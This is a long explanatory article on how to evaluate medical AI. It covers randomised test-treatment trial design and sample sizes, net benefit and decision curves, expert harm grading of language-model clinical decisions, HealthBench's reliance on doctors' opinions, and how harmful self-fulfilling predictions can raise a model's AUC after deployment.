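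Next, the researchers choose what the comparison group gets. In the Kenyan trial, the comparison clinicians used the same electronic record without the AI, so the trial tested the AI and not the record. The English mammography trial compared the software with a second reader. This can show whether the software could replace the second reader, but it doesn't directly show how much the software helps a single reader. The researchers should also record whether clinicians in the comparison group consult a chatbot on their own phones, since that would make the groups more alike.

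A third option is to run the AI on everyone but show the result for only half the patients, chosen at random. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) calls this random disclosure. It suits software because analysing a scan a second time does nothing to the patient. Researchers can later identify the patients in the comparison group whom the AI flagged and see what happened to them. But they need a rule for urgent findings, because few people would accept hiding a probable brain haemorrhage for the sake of a trial.

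Hot and colleagues also want the protocol to specify how each test result leads to a treatment. One of their examples is a trial of two swallowing tests in 126 outpatients at high risk of pneumonia from inhaling food. The result determined whether a patient changed diet and eating habits or had a feeding tube, and the researchers counted cases of pneumonia. In some trials, doctors are told only to take the result into account, which is closer to ordinary practice but makes the trial harder to repeat elsewhere.

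The outcome has to be something a better diagnosis could change during the follow-up period. The Kenyan researchers used treatment failure within 14 days, a composite of several kinds of event. Two weeks is long enough to notice an infection that didn't clear up, but not a missed cancer. Combining events gives the researchers more to count, but may mix minor problems with serious ones.

Drug trials use placebos so that patients and doctors don't know who is getting the drug. Hot and colleagues note that this kind of blinding is generally impossible in test-treatment trials, since the doctor has to see the result to act on it. The people who judge the outcome can still be blinded. Recording a death takes little judgment, but "treatment failure" is open to interpretation, and someone who likes the AI might interpret it generously. In Kenya, a panel of experts decided which events counted. Researchers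 can keep such a panel blind by removing every mention of the AI from the records. They also need to contact both groups equally often, or they'll find more problems in the group they check more.

If the two groups end up equally healthy, the overall result won't show why. The AI may have been no more accurate than the doctors, the doctors may have ignored it, or the treatment may not have worked. Researchers therefore need to record what the AI advised and what the doctor did.

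### How many patients a trial needs

Most patients in a test-treatment trial can't contribute to a difference between the groups, because the test doesn't change their care. If a doctor would have prescribed the same antibiotic with or without the AI, the AI doesn't affect whether the patient recovers, except through reassurance or speed.

Suppose an AI system changes the care of 50 out of every 1,000 patients. It halves their risk of a bad outcome, from 20% (10 patients) to 10% (5 patients). The other 950 patients have 10 bad outcomes with or without the AI, so the total falls from 20 to 15, or from 2.0% to 1.5% of all 1,000 patients.

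Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, give the standard formula for comparing two such rates. A slightly simpler version, which gives almost the same answer, is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of patients in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. Here the calculation is

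7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients in each group.

The result depends heavily on how doctors respond to the AI. If they ignored half of its useful suggestions, the rate would fall only to 1.75%, and the trial would need about 46,200 patients in each group.

These figures assume that researchers randomise individual patients. If they randomise clinicians, they need more people, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The clinician may be unusually careful, or may work in a poor district. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity on a scale where 0 means that patients of the same clinician are no more alike than any others and 1 means that they all have the same outcome. Researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation. The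 Kenyan trial had about 94 patients per clinician. With a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is

1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93,

so each group needs about 20,800 patients. That makes 41,600 patients in all, under about 440 clinicians. If the correlation were 0.05, each group would need about 61,000. Having each clinician enrol more patients doesn't help as much as one might expect. With twice as many patients each, the trial would still need about 330 clinicians.

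The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients, less than a quarter of 41,600. On the same assumptions, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a fall of about half, from 2.0% to 1.0%. It found no significant difference in treatment failure, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that every device should have an outcome trial with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. That would be enough to detect a change in a common bad outcome, for example a fall from 20% to 15%. If only 2% of patients have a bad outcome without the device, a trial with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect a fall to about 0.6%, but not a smaller one. Many useful systems would fail to show a benefit in a trial of that size.

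### Making trials cheaper

A trial with 41,600 patients is expensive, but buying software that doesn't work is expensive too. At an assumed $1,000 per patient, the trial would cost about $42 million, roughly a tenth of what Americans were spending each year on computer-aided mammography. However, the developer would have to pay for the trial, while insurers would get the savings. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors value start-ups mainly for getting cleared, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit. It would make more sense for public insurers or health services to pay for trials of the products they expect to spend most on.

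Researchers can also follow only the patients whose care would depend on which test was used. In a discordance design, every patient has both tests, and researchers randomise only those whose results disagree, treating half according to one test and half according to the other. In the example above, the AI and the doctor disagree about 50 patients in 1,000, and acting on the AI's result reduces these patients' risk from 20% to 10%. Detecting that reduction takes about 200 patients in each group. To find 400 disagreements, the researchers would have to assess 8,000 people, compared with 21,600 in the ordinary trial, and they would need to follow only the 400.

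The saving isn't always so large. Elzner and colleagues give the example of two tests for blocked fallopian tubes in women having trouble conceiving, which disagree in as few as 8.4% of women. To detect a rise in successful pregnancies from 48% to 58% among the women whose results disagree, a trial would need 780 such women, and so 9,286 women in total.

With AI, a discordance design would work best for a yes-or-no question such as whether to send a patient for a biopsy. The doctor would have to record a decision before seeing the AI's answer, then accept that a coin toss might overrule it. Many doctors would refuse if they felt sure of their decision. Hot and colleagues also warn that doctors may treat a patient differently once they know that the tests disagree. But the design can show which kind of disagreement matters. For example, trusting the AI might be wise when it clears a patient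 the doctor suspects has cancer, but not when it flags someone the doctor would send home, or the other way round.

Before a trial starts, researchers have to estimate how common the disease is, how accurate the tests are and how well the treatments work, and bad estimates also waste money. *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study* and the paper by Elzner and colleagues both deal with correcting the sample size partway through. In the method of Elzner and colleagues, researchers recruit part of the planned number and work out the overall success rate without looking at which group did better, so they can't be tempted to stop when the results look good. They then recalculate how many patients they need. In simulations, this method achieved the intended power, while trials with a fixed size tended to be too large or too small.

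### Models that change before the trial ends

Abulibdeh and colleagues want more trials but accept that a model may be out of date before its trial ends. Some trials can be fast. The Kenyan researchers enrolled all their patients in under three months and needed to follow each for only two weeks, but the results did not come out until June 2026, almost a year after enrolment ended. Trials that have to wait for cancers or strokes take much longer.

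A platform trial can keep running while the models change. Researchers set up one protocol and one comparison group, add new candidates as they arrive, and drop those that fail. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends this design for testing treatments for diseases such as ALS and Alzheimer's, and cites I-SPY 2, a platform trial in breast cancer, as a well-known example. For diagnostic AI, the comparison group could receive usual care while clinicians used a different model for each of the other groups. With 10,800 patients per group, testing three models would take 64,800 people in separate trials, but 43,200 with a shared comparison group. If usual care improves over the years, researchers would have to compare each model with patients enrolled at the same time, so they could not make full use of earlier comparison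 patients when testing a model that joined late.

Researchers could also reuse patients' data from a finished trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a design for this called BRIDGE and tests it in case studies on mammograms, heart tracings and health records for sepsis. Suppose a hospital has completed a trial of one sepsis model, and an updated model would have given the same result for 90% of the patients. Those patients' doctors would presumably have made the same decisions, so their outcomes can count towards the new trial. The researchers need new patients mainly to learn about the other 10%. This works only if the earlier patients would have had comparable care and outcomes in the new trial, which becomes less likely as treatments change. The design is also better suited to models that return a risk score than to chatbots, whose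 wording may affect what a doctor does.

A trial can also remain useful after its model is no longer used, because its results can supply the treatment step in linked evidence for later models. People who favour accuracy studies and people who favour trials would still disagree about how similar the later models' patients have to be to those in the trial.

### Withholding a tool from half the patients

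*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that patients can claim access to medical AI as part of their right to health, but only where it significantly improves their outcomes. If so, the right doesn't apply to a tool whose effect on outcomes is unknown, and a trial can withhold that tool from half the patients without violating it, though some doctors may still feel that this is wrong. The paper is more optimistic about the evidence, calling it abundant and counting earlier detection of disease among the benefits. But South Korea's thyroid scans also detected disease earlier, and the patients who didn't have them were probably better off.

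Similarly, on Fenton's figures, women at clinics without computer-aided mammography lost no clear benefit and avoided some false alarms and biopsies. A doctor who feels sure that a tool helps may be right, but radiologists presumably felt sure about this software in 2002. An independent committee can check the results during a trial and stop it if one group is clearly doing better.

The objection is stronger where the alternative to AI is no diagnosis. A rural clinic with an X-ray machine and no radiologist has little to lose from software that has proved accurate in similar places, and its staff might reasonably resent being told to wait. But few health services can install a system everywhere at once. If a ministry can afford to equip only 20 of its 100 clinics each year, it could choose the order by lottery. The clinics still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and the rollout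 would take no longer.

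## The case for estimating consequences before a system is used

Outcome trials are too large and slow to screen every new model. Some researchers therefore want to estimate what a model's answers would do to patients before anyone acts on them. They run the model on stored cases, as in an accuracy test, but score each answer by its expected consequences, so that missing a treatable cancer lowers a model's score more than ordering an unnecessary scan. A hospital choosing among six models could then run a trial of only the one or two that score best.

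### Weighing one error against another

Net benefit needs a weight for false positives, such as the tenth or the quarter in the earlier biopsy example. Doctors rarely think in such fractions, but they can often say how likely a disease would have to be before they acted. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, and so does a biopsy if the risk is above 10%. At exactly 10%, one patient in ten benefits from the biopsy, nine have it needlessly, and the doctor thinks the total benefit and harm are equal. The doctor therefore judges the harm of one needless biopsy to be a ninth of the benefit of a warranted one.

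In general, if p is the risk at which one would act, the weight is p/(1 − p), and

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The table compares two models with the simpler policies of acting on everyone and acting on no one.

| | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Net benefit, p = 10% | Net benefit, p = 20% |
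|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 180 | 80% | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Model B | 60 | 45 | 91.5% | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Act on everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 | −0.125 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, model A scores 0.080 − 0.180 × 1/9 = 0.060, which is equivalent to finding 60 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Model A is better than model B at this threshold, even though it makes 200 mistakes to model B's 85, because it finds 20 more ill patients and its 135 extra false positives offset the benefit of only 15 true positives. Model B is better for a doctor who wouldn't act until the risk reached 20%. The two models score the same at a threshold of about 13%.

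Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that accuracy is a special case of net benefit, with p set at 50%. Anyone who ranks models by accuracy therefore treats a missed illness and a needless treatment as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can lead to death, while needless treatment can lead to erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and AUC at the third, which specialises in health.

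Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compared 32 measures using a real model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had cancer. At a risk threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women for more extensive surgery, and 414 of them had cancer, for a net benefit of 0.44. Operating extensively on all 894 would have a net benefit of 0.43. At this threshold, the difference is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women. When they adjusted the model so that its predicted risks matched the observed ones more closely, its accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. They recommend reporting net benefit alongside AUC and calibration, and warn against using accuracy to assess a model.

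Net benefit, like accuracy, can partly account for overdiagnosis if researchers choose carefully what counts as disease. Vickers and colleagues, for example, count only high-grade prostate cancers. The threshold also reflects how well treatment works. Like the break-even risk in the example of small lung clots, it is lower when treatment is more effective.

Two models can have the same net benefit but make different mixtures of errors, as *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) notes. A model that found 60 of the 100 ill patients with no false positives would match model A's net benefit of 0.060 but send 20 more ill people home. The net benefit formula also assumes a choice between acting and not acting. *The continuous net benefit*, by Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, extends it to decisions with more than two options, such as how soon a patient should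 come back for another scan.

### The risk behind the most likely diagnosis

To use a threshold, a doctor needs to know the patient's risk, and many AI systems give only the name of the most likely disease. Suppose a system gives a patient a 70% chance of a benign disease that kills 0.1% of people who have it, and a 30% chance of a dangerous one that kills 20%. The patient's risk of death is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.0607,

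or about 6%. A doctor who sees only the top diagnosis and looks up its death rate will think the risk is 0.1%. In an accuracy study, the system would be right about 70% of such patients, and its score would be the same whether the other 30% had a pulled muscle or a torn artery.

In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) work through a fuller example of a patient with chest discomfort. Acid reflux has a probability of 52% and muscle pain 18%, while three dangerous causes share the remaining 30%. With their illustrative death rates, the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 5.57%, compared with 0.1% for reflux alone. Aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, has a probability of only 4% but accounts for 20 of the 56 deaths and cardiac arrests expected among 1,000 such patients.

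Reporting only the top diagnosis omits the probabilities of the others. It also makes it easy to use the wrong death rate. Patients whom a system labels as having reflux will die more often than patients who really have it, because the labelled group includes people with dissections that the system missed. A developer could correct the death rate by following the labelled patients and reporting how many die, but it would still be an average across people at very different risk.

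Such errors can decide whether a patient gets a scan. Humpherys and Jones imagine an American insurer that pays for a CT scan if the 30-day risk is at least 2%. If the doctor's request carries only the code for reflux, the insurer's software puts the risk at 0.1% and denies the scan. It would approve the scan if the request included the full list of probabilities.

Averaging over diagnoses gives the right risk only if each diagnosis is as dangerous for this patient as for others who have it. In the two-disease example, suppose the dangerous disease kills 5% of patients with normal blood pressure and 50% of those in shock. The true risk is then about 1.6% for a patient with normal blood pressure and 15% for one in shock, so the averaged estimate of 6% is wrong for both. The system's probabilities must also be right for the place where doctors use it. In another example from Humpherys and Jones,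 a breast-imaging system trained where suspicious lesions are rare moves to a clinic where they are common. For the same image, the correct estimate of the cancer risk rises from 2.5% to 4.6%, but the system still reports the old probabilities.

The death rates must also come from patients whose care resembles what this patient will get. If the system's warning leads to an immediate operation, the old death rate for dissection no longer applies. Humpherys and Jones accept that a bad average can be worse than a well-chosen label. All their figures are invented, and they leave it to future studies to test whether doctors make better decisions when they see probabilities.

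### Grading each decision for harm

A list of diseases and death rates doesn't show what the AI would do next. Other researchers ask experts to judge how much harm an AI's recommendations could cause. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) does this for cases in which a doctor writes to a specialist for advice. It includes doing nothing as an option, to show how harmful inaction would be. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the recommendations of the AI systems in that benchmark could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test that the AI should have recommended and didn't.

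In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) graded whole sequences of AI decisions. They used 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV, an American database of hospital records, and 108 written cases from a public benchmark called ASCENT. They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, the AI saw its own earlier decisions and the results that doctors could have had by then, but not the doctors' opinions. It then chose tests and treatments and said whether the patient should stay in hospital.

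Each decision received one grade for validity, from 2 (acceptable) to 0 (unacceptable), and another for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). A decision took the grade of its worst part, including anything important that the AI left out, and a harm grade of 2 or 3 made it potentially unsafe. The grades are separate because a pointless blood test may be unacceptable but harmless, while a reasonable operation may be risky.

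A language model graded every decision. It had the final diagnosis but was instructed to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. Chen and colleagues didn't trust the model alone to judge harm, so people with clinical backgrounds also graded a sample of 300 sequences. Three of them independently graded each decision, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The figures below come from these human grades, weighted to represent all the sequences. They cover only sequences that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

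| Source of cases | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

On the Chinese cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6% of the time, but 35.2% of the sequences that reached one included a potentially unsafe decision. It therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially unsafe decision in about 59% of cases. Ranking systems by accuracy also put some of them in the wrong order for safety. Google's Gemma-3-27B got the diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct sequences more often included a potentially harmful decision. As in the consultation benchmark, the most common failure was leaving out something urgent. The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the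 last stage before discharge.

Some of these percentages look worse than they are because longer cases give an AI more chances to fail. If each of four decisions independently had a 20% chance of being unsafe, 59% of sequences would include at least one unsafe decision. The three sources are also hard to compare because data rules barred GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the American records, and neither ran on ASCENT. Judging whether the AI is more dangerous than ordinary care would require the same grades for the doctors who treated these patients.

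Clinicians also disagree about harm, which is a more basic difficulty. In a pilot study, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether an error was potentially unsafe was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians in the main study. The grades also concern foreseeable harm, and no patient received the AI's care.

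Chen and colleagues also tested whether correcting the AI would make it safe. When they told it only to reconsider a decision, it fixed 24.8% of its errors. When they explained the problem and gave the right action, it fixed 73.6%. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two stages in 30.2% of cases with an explanation and 19.7% of cases without one. The AI sometimes seems to have kept following a correction after new results made it out of date.

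### HealthBench and the problem of doctors' opinions

Grading by experts is expensive, so researchers try to have experts write down their standards once and use software to apply them. The best-known example is HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes it as 5,000 health conversations, largely written by AI models, for which 262 doctors produced 48,562 grading criteria. Each criterion names something an answer should include or avoid. For example, a criterion might give points for telling a person with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

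Once the criteria exist, anyone can reuse them cheaply. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of them to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows in its search results. Points can also reflect how much an omission matters, which makes HealthBench closer to an estimate of consequences than a count of correct diagnoses. But the points come from doctors' judgment, not from data on what happens to patients. An answer can also make up for a dangerous omission by earning points elsewhere. (HealthBench Professional, a newer version, uses 525 tasks from clinicians' own conversations with AI.)

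OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with 60,896 grades from doctors and found that the model agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. That isn't a very high standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that doctors split on 22.5% of the answers and criteria they graded. Differences in doctors' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and most of the rest was specific to the case. Doctors disagreed more often when a conversation left out relevant information, but no more often than usual when the medical evidence was uncertain. Writing more complete cases might therefore reduce disagreement a little.

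In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) object that agreement doesn't show whether anyone is right. They looked at the 5,105 HealthBench examples in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether an answer was factually accurate.

| | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
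| GPT-4.1: inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three agreed on 3,380 examples, or 66.2%. Suppose they were right about all of these. If GPT-4.1 was wrong about all the others, it would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If it was right about all the others, it would be 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%. Both extremes fit the same table. GPT-4.1 is probably somewhere in between, but counting agreements cannot show where. Like any expert panel, the clinicians would also mark down a model that was more accurate than they were.

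### Scoring models against recorded outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid think most medical AI research has this problem. Researchers test models against guidelines, drug labels and clinicians' opinions, which are people's summaries of the evidence, when they could use records of what happened to treated patients. The death rates and thresholds in the earlier examples depend on how well treatment works, so a mistake in these summaries would also distort an estimate of a diagnosis's consequences.

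Kaul and Khurshid describe a woman of 87 with heart failure whose ankles had swollen because of diltiazem, a heart drug. Doctors had prescribed furosemide for the swelling, and it was worsening her low potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, an AI service that draws on guidelines and research, advised more furosemide. Heart failure guidelines don't usually cover symptoms caused by an earlier prescription, and drug labels leave out uses that regulators haven't approved. In another case, a patient's pancreatitis cleared up on a cystic fibrosis drug, but an AI model called the drug ineffective, and automatic checks against the label accepted that answer as correct. When Kaul and Khurshid attached the published case report, the same model called the drug effective with low certainty. These cases show how a benchmark can go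 wrong, but they involve single patients who might have recovered anyway, and they don't show how often such errors happen.

Kaul and Khurshid examined a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found that only 789 were even nominally about planning or recommending treatment. Of those, 702 took guidelines or human opinion as the truth. They counted 180 evaluations that focused on treatment and could be reused as benchmarks, and only 16 of these used real patient outcomes. They also found that about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional closely matched a passage in a guideline or similar document, while studies of actual practice find that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap is bad practice, but some may be doctors adapting treatment to the patient, which the criteria would miss.

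*GAPS* (2025) proposes the opposite remedy. It criticises HealthBench for not tying its criteria to published evidence, and generates criteria automatically from authoritative guidelines. This would make grading more consistent and may be enough for common conditions whose guidelines are based on good trials, but it would not help the patient with swollen ankles.

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models on long-term patient records and test how well they predict the results of randomised trials. For example, a model given the design of a trial of blood thinners might estimate how many patients in each group had a clot or a serious bleed. A model trained on the published results could simply repeat them, so the test needs trials whose results came out after the model's training ended. Where no trial exists, they would use patient records kept out of training. They would still rely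 on human opinion for qualities such as empathy.

One objection is that training on patients' records violates privacy. They reply that developers already train on scans and clinical notes, that outcomes are no more sensitive than these, and that researchers can study the effects of treatment in groups without exposing individuals. They concede that most medical databases aren't ready for large-scale training and that published text is easier to get, so they expect the change to take years.

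Others point out that trials are flawed too. Patients drop out, many trials are small, and they often exclude the old and very ill. Kaul and Khurshid think researchers can model some of these biases, because trial designs are public, and can study subgroups using data on individual participants. They also argue that AI should eventually help write better guidelines, in reply to the objection that any usable medical AI must follow existing ones. They deny that their proposal would devalue work on diagnosis, but they want researchers to estimate, at least roughly, how much each improvement in diagnosis would improve treatment outcomes.

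### What the estimates take for granted

Any estimate of consequences depends on someone's values. Clinicians from different countries told Van Calster and colleagues that they might operate on an ovarian tumour at a cancer risk anywhere from 5% to 40%. At one end, a doctor would accept 19 unnecessary extensive operations to treat one cancer, and at the other, one and a half. Researchers can deal with this by plotting net benefit across the whole range, which is called a decision curve. The ovarian model did better than operating extensively on everyone or on no one at every threshold in the range, so the clinicians didn't have to agree. Models A and B change places at 13%, so there the choice of threshold decides which one a hospital should buy. (Patients might set it differently from their doctors.)

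The estimates also assume that people will do what the model implies. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics assumes a decision-maker who treats the model's score as a true probability and always acts at the best threshold. But doctors may get tired of false alarms. Suppose they act on 90% of model B's flags but only 70% of model A's, because most of A's are wrong, and that they ignore true and false alarms equally often. At the 10% threshold, A's net benefit falls from 0.060 to 0.042 and B's from 0.055 to about 0.050, which makes B the better model. Researchers can't get these percentages from stored cases, so they have to watch doctors use the models.

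A model can even harm patients because doctors believe its predictions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe such cases as harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model might predict that certain cancer patients will die soon, and their doctors might then withhold a treatment that would have saved some of them. The additional deaths would make the model look successful in an evaluation that checked only the accuracy of its predictions.

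Recorded outcomes have a different weakness because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half of them severely, and treatment halves everyone's risk of death. Without treatment, 40% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones die. Doctors treat 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. Among the 500 treated patients, 80 severe cases and 5 mild ones die, or 17%. Among the 500 untreated patients, 40 severe cases and 40 mild ones die, or 16%. A model trained on these totals would estimate no benefit from a treatment that halves the risk of death.

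Comparing severe cases only with other severe cases solves the problem if the records show who was severely ill. But doctors often base treatment decisions on things nobody recorded, such as how frail the patient looked. Kaul and Khurshid therefore prefer to test models against randomised trials, but trials exist for only some of the treatments that a general diagnostic system might lead to. Simulations of long-term benefit, such as how many cancers AI-assisted colonoscopy might prevent, must fill similar gaps with assumptions.

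Errors of this kind matter less when a hospital is deciding which models to reject. A model is a poor candidate for a trial if its net benefit is lower than that of acting on everyone or on no one at every threshold a reasonable doctor might use. A high net benefit is harder to interpret, because it may depend on doctors following advice they would ignore in practice.

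## The case for tracking outcomes after a system is in use

Once a hospital has installed an AI system, it can check whether doctors follow the system's advice. Some researchers think evaluation should concentrate on the period after installation, since a system's effect depends on the hospital, the staff and the version of the software. For example, a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may save lives where a nurse calls a doctor at once but do nothing where the message goes unread. Trials show what happened in other places, often with an earlier version, so on this view every hospital should measure what happens to its own patients for as long as it uses the system.

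A clinical AI system also changes when someone updates its model, instructions or tools, and when a hospital redesigns the record templates that the system reads (*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, 2026). Live use can also reveal faults that tests on stored cases missed. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes live records of BEACON, a model that predicts organ failure. When laboratory results went out of date, BEACON's risk scores dropped from 0.18 to 0.01. The model had apparently learned to treat recent tests as a sign that doctors were worried, so a falling score could look reassuring when it meant only that nobody had taken blood recently. The developers had expected an effect like this but hadn't detected it before release.

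Few developers plan to look for such faults. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. They propose statistical tests to detect changes in a model's input data and declines in its performance. Such tests could well have detected BEACON's problem. But people who want to track outcomes think accuracy is the wrong thing to monitor, because a model can become more accurate by harming patients.

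### How harming patients can raise a model's accuracy

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, gives the fullest version of this argument. It concerns models that predict what will happen to patients and that doctors use to decide whom to treat.

In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

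Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half with slow tumours and half with fast ones, and the hospital treats them all at first. These invented figures show what the model does:

| | Before the model | With the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours, alive at six months | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Fast tumours, alive at six months | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All patients, alive at six months | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
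| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, a slow tumour counts as a prediction of survival. Before the model came into use, 350 of the 600 survivors had slow tumours, and 250 of the 400 patients who died had fast ones, so

AUC = ½ × 350/600 + ½ × 250/400 = 0.60.

Afterwards, 350 of the 500 survivors had slow tumours and 350 of the 500 people who died had fast ones, which gives an AUC of 0.70. Although 100 more people died within six months than before, anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

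Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They call it harmful if any group of patients does worse than under the old way of deciding on treatment. Their main result is that a model can be both. They prove this for a deliberately simple case in which the model divides patients into two groups by a single feature, and the proportion of patients in each group stays the same. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome.

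Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one group, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together. They can move apart because the patients who were expected to do well do even better, or because the others do even worse. The AUC is the same measure in both cases, but someone who knows the old treatment policy can work out which has happened:

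| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients expected to do badly | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients expected to do badly | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

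The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. An example for the last row is a model that identifies people at high risk of a heart attack so that they can be given a new preventive drug. If the drug works, the high-risk people have fewer heart attacks and become harder to tell apart from everyone else, so the AUC falls. A hospital that switched the model off in response would lose a useful tool. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. If staff use it to prevent readmissions, its predictions turn out wrong.

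Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment harms no group, the model's AUC cannot fall, however accurate the model was to begin with. If everyone had the treatment before, those who lose it are harmed whenever it would have helped them. Doctors make decisions like this in small-cell lung cancer, where they use prognostic scores to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and some had an AUC that rose by more than 0.1.

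Hospitals seldom treat everybody or nobody, and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to later work. They offer their table as a way to work out afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital introduced it without a proper evaluation, and they don't recommend it for judging new models.

The argument is also weaker for a system that identifies a disease the patient already has. Treating lung cancer doesn't change the result of a biopsy taken the week before. It is stronger when treatment can prevent the outcome the system predicts, as is often the case with sepsis alerts.

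### What calibration can and can't reveal

Checking calibration would have revealed the change in the radiotherapy example. The model still predicts a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive.

Now suppose that radiotherapy had been shortening these patients' lives, and that stopping it raised their survival from 50% to 70%. The model's predictions for them would again be wrong by 20 percentage points. Its AUC would fall to 0.50, no better than chance, because both groups would now have the same survival. Although 100 more people would be alive, the model would seem to have failed by both measures.

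A doctor would be right to worry if fewer patients survived than the model predicted. But this compares today's patients with those in the old records, and survival could also have dropped because the hospital had begun to receive sicker patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each group of patients, either treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which seems slightly too strong. If radiotherapy had done nothing for people with fast tumours, withdrawing it would have left survival and calibration unchanged and still spared them the side effects. But good calibration in use, which a hospital would normally find reassuring, is evidence that the model has not improved the outcome it predicts.

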